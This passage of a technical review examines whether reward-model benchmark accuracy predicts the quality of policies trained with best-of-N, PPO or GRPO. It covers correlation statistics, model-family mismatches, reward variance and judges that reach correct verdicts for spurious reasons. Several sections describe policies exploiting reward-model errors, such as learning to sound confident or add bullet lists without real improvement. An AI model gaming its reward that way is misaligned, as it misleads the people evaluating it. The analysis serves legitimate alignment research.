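| Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine models in the top row are the fairest test because they suit the policy and none is deliberately bad. The paper also lists their scores on four other benchmarks, so readers can calculate how well each benchmark predicts the outcomes.

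| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-N | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| RM-Bench | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| PPE-Correctness | 0.64 | −0.44 |

With nine points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant. None of the PPO correlations comes close. The 95 percent interval around −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so the data are compatible with a strong negative relationship, no relationship or a moderate positive one. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 would take almost 30 reward models.

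The problem is worse because the nine policies all scored within 1.2 points of one another. Two of their reward models have the same listed starting model, data, learning rate and number of training passes, but one led to a policy score of 59.5 and the other to 60.3. That 0.8-point difference is two-thirds of the whole range. If repeating nearly the same recipe changes the score that much, most of the ordering among the nine could be noise, which would hide any real correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality.

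The best-of-N figures also depend heavily on one reward model. It scored lowest on RewardBench 2 and did worst in best-of-N, by more than three points. Without it, the 0.71 falls to 0.35.

The negative signs therefore don't show that accuracy harms a policy. It is safer to conclude that accuracy made very little difference in this range. The nine reward models scored from 76.2 to 85.9 on the original RewardBench. The lowest-scoring model produced the best policy, at 60.7, and the highest-scoring model produced a policy at 60.4.

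The Self-Taught Evaluator's seed model scored 76.1 on RewardBench, and the trained judge scored 88.3. Most of that gain falls in the range where these PPO results were flat. The seed and the trained judge might therefore produce similar policies in a similar PPO setup, although these runs used scalar reward models and so don't test this directly. In best-of-N, the reward model that scored 85.9 did 2.3 points better than the one that scored 76.2, so the gain could matter more there.

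### Reward models from another branch of the family

Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and the best results in best-of-N, but they barely improved the policy in PPO. The gap remained when PPO was rerun with a weaker penalty on policy drift, so the original penalty setting alone doesn't explain it.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta trained the first and Ai2 the second, and this separate training was evidently enough to hurt performance. Reward models built on Tulu but trained only on Skywork's data also did somewhat worse, which the team attributes to a mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and those used in PPO.

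These mismatches can make a benchmark misleading. Across the 14 models that remain after excluding the three reversed-label models, RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of 0.65 with best-of-N results but −0.72 with PPO results. For the original RewardBench, the correlation with PPO results is −0.81. Of the 14, the model that scores highest on RewardBench 2 gives the best result in best-of-N but the worst policy in PPO.

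It isn't clear how general the family effect is. InternLM2-7B is not from the Llama family, yet it produced one of the better Llama policies in the Chatbot Arena experiment. That experiment used DPO, in which the policy learned from a fixed set of its own earlier answers. The effect may be stronger when the reward model scores new answers throughout training.

*RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Self-taught judges could suit this approach because their recipes need no new preference labels. A developer could train a judge starting from the policy's own model. These runs did not test whether that would avoid the family effect.

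### Benchmarks for cultural and personal preferences

Two newer studies test how well benchmarks predict the quality of trained policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark with 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures. Each item has one answer that suits the culture in question and three that don't. The paper compares CARB with M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench into other languages.

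Researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train J1, and tested the resulting policies on cultural knowledge and open-ended questions. CARB scores accounted for more than 60 percent of the variation in the policies' results, while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10 percent. CARB scores were also the better predictor of results in best-of-N runs with 20 reward models.

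Accuracy on CARB predicted the outcome even though the 17 reward models had different base models, which is some evidence against a family effect strong enough to make every benchmark useless. The results also show how much the match between benchmark and goal matters, since CARB resembles the tests of the finished policies and M-RewardBench mostly measures other things. M-RewardBench could still be a good guide to reasoning or safety despite its low correlation with cultural tests, but a developer should look for a benchmark close to the policy's intended use.

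Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, studied answers tailored to individual users. In each pair of answers, both are of good general quality, but only the chosen one meets the user's criteria. They used six scalar reward models to steer a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger Qwen model check the policy's answers against each user's criteria. Accuracy in the table is the unweighted average over the benchmark's three subject areas.

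| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-N score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The original policy scored about 0.136. PPO with the least accurate reward model, which was not much better than guessing, more than doubled that score and produced the second-best policy, close behind the best. InternLM2-20B was over 11 points more accurate than that reward model, but training with it lowered the policy's score below the original.

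Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, but the Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. An older set of personalized benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, but with six models a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. Removing InternLM2-1.8B alone would raise the PPO correlation to 0.90. Ma and colleagues defend their rankings by noting that they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per subject area, which makes the accuracies precise but still leaves only six reward models to compare.

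### When accuracy is informative enough

Researchers disagree over whether accuracy is a "weak" predictor partly because they are comparing different uses of reward models. A developer who wants to pick the best of 16 answers has good reason to choose a reward model by accuracy. Wen and colleagues and the RewardBench 2 team both found clear positive correlations between accuracy and best-of-N performance, although the small personalization study did not.

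Accuracy also helps researchers reject bad reward models before they spend a lot of compute on PPO. For the nine suitable Tulu reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is −0.26. Adding the three trained on reversed labels raises it to 0.88. The worst of these scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, so even a crude benchmark would have been enough to reject it before PPO.

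Benchmark accuracy is least helpful for choosing among decent reward models for PPO. A developer would do better to check that the reward model comes from the same lineage as the policy and that its training prompts resemble those in the PPO run. After that, short trial runs with two or three candidates would probably be more informative than a difference of a point or two in benchmark accuracy.

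### Scalar models and self-taught judges

Nearly all the reward models in these experiments were scalar. The best-of-N findings seem the most likely to apply to self-taught judges, because a judge that is right more often in single comparisons should also pick better answers in a knockout tournament. The PPO findings are less certain to apply, because PPO requires converting a pairwise judge's verdict to a number, and that verdict can change with the order of the answers.

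Wang and colleagues trained no policy with the Self-Taught Evaluator, so their paper offers no direct evidence on whether benchmark accuracy predicts policy quality. J-Zero trains its answering model with a judge that learns alongside it, but training the two together doesn't by itself show how much a more accurate judge would have improved the answering model.

A direct test of the premise would be fairly simple. Researchers could train the same policy twice, once with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge and once with the Self-Taught Evaluator built from it, and repeat each run several times to measure the noise. A difference in model family couldn't explain the result, because one judge is built from the other. If the second set of policies were clearly better, that would show that the 12.3-point gain on RewardBench came with an improvement in training. Researchers could then train policies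 with the intermediate judges from rounds 1 to 4 to see whether the policies improve along with the score or level off early.

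## Why judges with equal accuracy can train unequal policies

Two reward models can rank the same share of benchmark pairs correctly and still train very different policies. One may make errors that the policy can easily exploit. Another may give nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes, which slows learning. A judge that writes rationales may also reach correct verdicts for bad reasons, and its verdicts can become wrong once the policy's answers change.

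### Optimization finds the reward model's errors

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring answer, and an answer can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Wen and colleagues describe this with the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. They write

score = true quality + noise

and assume that both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero and that the noise is independent of the quality. If q is the variance of the quality and e the variance of the noise, an answer with score c has

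expected quality = c × q / (q + e)

When the variances are equal, the fraction q / (q + e) is one half. An answer that scores 3 then has an expected quality of 1.5, and the rest of its score is noise. Sampling more answers might raise the top score to 4, but the top answer's expected quality would rise only to 2.

The same fraction determines accuracy. The reward model misranks two answers when the difference in noise outweighs the difference in quality and points the other way. Wen and colleagues calculate the accuracy numerically, but for normal distributions there is also a short formula:

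accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√(q / (q + e))) / π

| Accuracy on random pairs | Share of a high score that reflects quality |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, noise would account for the same share of the score in equally accurate reward models, and true quality would never fall as the score rose.

Wen and colleagues tested ten reward models using best-of-N with up to 1,280 answers per prompt. Some pairings of a proxy with a "true" reward model fell far from the predicted curve, and pairings with similar accuracy behaved differently. When the model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth, stronger selection barely lowered true scores. When a model trained with 15 percent of its labels flipped served as the truth, true scores eventually fell for nearly every proxy, which the formula doesn't allow. Wen and colleagues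 suspect that other forms of Goodhart's law caused these deviations.

The noise argument explains why policies perform worse than their reward scores suggest, but it can't predict which of two equally accurate reward models will train the better policy. A likely reason is that it assumes independent noise. A reward model that overrates a confident tone does so in every answer, so a policy can learn to sound confident. Random errors on individual answers give the policy no such pattern to learn, although best-of-N still selects answers that were overrated by chance. Benchmark accuracy counts both kinds of error equally.

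### Scores that are too close together

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how quickly a policy learns. They focus on reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the answers a policy is likely to write. PPO and GRPO both train the policy toward answers with above-average scores, so the policy barely changes if all its likely answers score about the same. Razin and colleagues call this a flat objective landscape.

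Suppose a policy chooses among three answers, and two reward models rank them identically.

| Answer | Probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 49.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, mediocre | 49.5% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| C, nonsense | 1% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both models rank every pair correctly, and their scores span the same range, but the reward variance is 0.27 for model 1 and 0.04 for model 2. In a simple policy with one adjustable weight per answer, the first training step shifts weight from B to A in proportion to the gap between the two answers' scores, so model 1 shifts it ten times as fast. Much of the signal from model 2 discourages C, which the policy almost never writes.

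Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least on the order of

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is. For simplified policies like the one in the example, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer far above all the others.

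They tested the theory on a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM standing in for human preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers, and made a sixth by compressing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They normalized all scores to the same scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
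|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

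Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect models, the true reward leveled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own score but not in true reward.

Which of the four was best also depended on the starting policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's poorly. This could partly explain why reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did badly with a Tulu policy in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

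Reward variance doesn't affect best-of-N, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. That fits the evidence that accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem of low variance, because it also multiplies the noise in the training signal. It made no real difference in Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests.

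### Turning verdicts into rewards

A judge that answers only A or B has no reward variance until a developer chooses a rule for turning its verdicts into numbers. Lai and colleagues had their judges compare each policy answer with a reference answer that another model had written in advance. A win earned +1 and anything else −1. If the policy wins with probability p, the variance is

4p(1 − p)

This is 1 when the policy wins half the time, 0.36 when it wins one time in ten, and 0.04 when it wins one time in a hundred. A reference answer that is far too good or far too weak therefore leaves the policy almost nothing to learn from, so the choice of reference can affect the speed of learning as much as the choice of judge.

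The effect is easy to see in GRPO, where a policy learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. If a policy beats the reference 5 percent of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight contain only losses. At a win rate of 50 percent, fewer than one group in a hundred is all wins or all losses. A developer may need to replace the reference answers as the policy improves.

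High reward variance alone doesn't make a judge useful for training. A judge that assigned rewards by coin toss would have the maximum variance, but a policy would learn nothing from it. Fixed rewards also don't show how much better one answer is, since a narrow win gets the same reward as a clear one.

Another option is to compare the policy's answers with one another and score each by its wins minus its losses (its Copeland score). With four answers and a consistent judge, the scores are 3, 1, −1 and −3. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) uses Copeland scores to train an image generator with GRPO, judging every pair in both orders. This generator's win rate over the original was 10.2 points higher than that of a generator trained on ratings, by one automatic measure of image preference. However, judging every pair in both orders takes 56 judgments for eight answers, and the scores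 are evenly spaced even if the answers are nearly equal in quality.

Judges can also give scores directly. Whitehouse and colleagues trained versions of J1 that compare two answers and output a verdict, a pair of scores, or both. The verdict-only version was just as accurate, so accuracy doesn't show that it provides less information for training. But a judge's scores aren't always a good training signal. *R3* (2025) found that GRPO with a generative reward model generally performed worse and less steadily than DPO with reward models of similar size, and attributed this to poorly calibrated scores. DPO with a pairwise self-taught judge avoids this problem because it needs no scores.

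Razin and colleagues worked with scalar reward models, and their results don't show whether training a self-taught judge raises or lowers reward variance. A developer could check this with little compute before training the policy, by sampling several of its answers per prompt and measuring how much their rewards differ.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong rationale

Lai and colleagues used two judges, the general model Qwen3-14B and the specialized RRM-32B, to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The judges' accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9 and 88.5 percent on RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general questions, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

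The judges differed in their rationales. In an example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly prefers the first answer, but its reason is the bullets. A policy trained with this judge could learn to write more bulleted lists without its answers becoming more sympathetic.

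Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses the real reason. Their fidelity score is the share of all items on which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious rate)

On RewardBench 2, the spurious rate was 20.1 percent for Qwen3-14B and 36.7 percent for RRM-32B, which gives fidelity scores of 70.2 and 56.0.

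They also trained judges of two sizes in two ways. One method rewarded any correct verdict, while the other, R-Align, rewarded a correct verdict only if the rationale also matched a reference. The last column shows the average test score of the policy trained with each judge. Before training, the policy scored 53.9.

| Judge | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Spurious rate | Fidelity | Policy average |
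|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, rewarded for verdicts | 89.2 | 25.9 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 89.8 | 21.7 | 70.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 20.1 | 70.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, rewarded for verdicts | 88.1 | 29.0 | 62.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 92.0 | 14.6 | 78.5 | 61.7 |

Training the 8B judge on verdicts raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but the policy trained with it was half a point worse. This comparison is close to the before-and-after test that the Self-Taught Evaluator still lacks, and it shows that a gain in benchmark accuracy may not carry over to the policy.

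The two trained 8B judges provide the clearest evidence that rationales matter. They share a starting model and training data, and their accuracies differ by less than 0.6 points on all three benchmarks, but the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored 2.1 points higher. R-Align's advantage with the 14B judges is harder to interpret because R-Align also improved accuracy.

Lai and colleagues report that policy quality has a much higher correlation with fidelity than with accuracy. They calculated these correlations from only seven policies, the six in the table and the one trained with RRM-32B. The paper gives the scores needed to recalculate the correlations without RRM-32B.

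| Benchmark | Accuracy, seven policies | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, seven policies | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.81 | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.66 | 0.924 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.220 | 0.65 | 0.963 | 0.92 |

Most of the contrast between fidelity and accuracy depends on one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, fidelity still predicts better, but accuracy no longer looks weak. Even with all seven policies, the 95 percent intervals on HelpSteer3 overlap, from about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity and from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. Fidelity seems useful for flagging a judge like RRM-32B, but seven policies are too few to establish how much better it predicts than accuracy in general.

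### Gemini 3 Pro as author and grader

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales and also decided whether each judge's rationale matched them, so fidelity might measure resemblance to Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious rate on all three benchmarks, including 1.7 percent on RewardBench 2. But GPT-5 in thinking mode had a rate of only 3.4 percent, so a model from another company could do nearly as well.

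To check Gemini's grading, Lai and colleagues had human annotators decide whether Qwen3-14B's rationale matched the reference on 53 HelpSteer3 items where its verdict was correct. Gemini's decisions agreed with the annotators' at an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the grading but doesn't show that the references were right, because the annotators took them as given.

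The references are most credible on HelpSteer3, where Gemini summarized comments from human reviewers. On RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini was told only which answer was labeled better and had to explain why. If the label was wrong, the explanation supported the worse answer. Each PPE-Preference label came from one voter, so the explanation was a guess at that person's reasons.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy in assessing rationales on 49 HelpSteer3 items rose from 73 percent to 92 percent when it compared their main points with human critiques. The same paper puts Gemini 2.5 Pro's own rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques at 26.1 percent on HelpSteer3, while Lai and colleagues report 12.4 percent. The absolute rates depend on the references and grading rules, so judges can be meaningfully compared only within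 one study.

A second group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points and measured what share of them a judge's rationale recovered. Training a judge only on verdicts lowered this share from 25.1 to 21.1 percent, while training on verdicts and reasons raised it to 37.2 percent. Under verdict-only training, the share of the judge's stated reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent.

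On a test of creative writing, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0, and the policy trained with the judge that learned from reasons scored 69.1. On hard general prompts, the difference was 2.1 points, which is within the margin of error. The judge trained on reasons was also 6.3 points more accurate on JudgeBench, so better rationales may not fully explain the better policy.

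### Unsound rationales in self-taught training

The Self-Taught Evaluator's filter checks only verdicts. Suppose nine of 15 sampled judgments reach the right verdict, but only five of those nine use sound reasoning. If one of the nine is chosen at random for the judge to imitate, there is a 44 percent chance that its reasoning is unsound.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* explains why judges are more likely than models that solve math problems to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Bad reasoning rarely produces the right number in a math problem, but a judge with two choices can guess correctly half the time.

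Neither Lai and colleagues nor Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a self-taught judge, so it is an inference that such judges have this problem. The inference is strongest for J1, which also learned from rewards for correct verdicts, and weaker for the Self-Taught Evaluator, which did not. The Self-Taught Evaluator's synthetic pairs may also make the right reason easy to find, since the rejected answer usually doesn't answer the question asked. Researchers could settle the matter by grading the rationales of the seed model and of each later round against HelpSteer3's human explanations.

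Even a sound rationale may not be the cause of a verdict. A judge can choose an answer because of its length and then write a sensible justification for it. Fidelity measures the stated reason, so it can miss this kind of bias.

### Different training pairs behind the same score

Li and colleagues show that the choice of training pairs can also produce reward models that differ but have nearly the same benchmark score. They trained two of their scoring layers for the same vision-language model, each on 15,000 caption pairs from a different part of the data. One part had edits that CLIP, a model that scores how well text fits an image, could detect, and the other had edits that CLIP missed, often because they came after its text length limit.

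| Test | Edits CLIP missed | Edits CLIP detected |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4 | 56.8 |

The 6.4-point difference in judging hallucinations (claims the image doesn't support) is unlikely to be due to chance, given 749 pairs. The difference in judging reasoning is less certain because that category has only 317 pairs.

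Two judges can get similar results on a benchmark's pairs and disagree elsewhere because different training pairs give their scoring layers different weights. Inside the model, a list of numbers represents each answer, and the scoring layer multiplies these numbers by its weights to get a score. Apart from some rescaling, the ideal weights are an average of the differences between the numbers for chosen and rejected answers, with pairs that the layer still gets wrong counting more.

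Li and colleagues also retrained a scoring layer on correct and incorrect answers from the models whose outputs it would rank. Its VL-RewardBench accuracy fell from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. But when it chose from 16 captions, the share that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 points lower among its choices than among the models' default captions. The same automatic check for absent objects had labeled the caption pairs used in training, so the result doesn't show that the chosen captions were better in other ways.

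These were scalar models selecting answers, and the evidence for an effect on trained policies is weaker. When Li and colleagues trained a policy with DPO, pairs chosen at random reduced hallucinations nearly as much as pairs chosen by a scoring layer. The selection result still matters for self-taught judges, because they also learn from constructed pairs. A developer who wants a judge to catch factual errors in a policy's answers may need to train it on those errors, even if training on answers to modified prompts gives a higher benchmark score.
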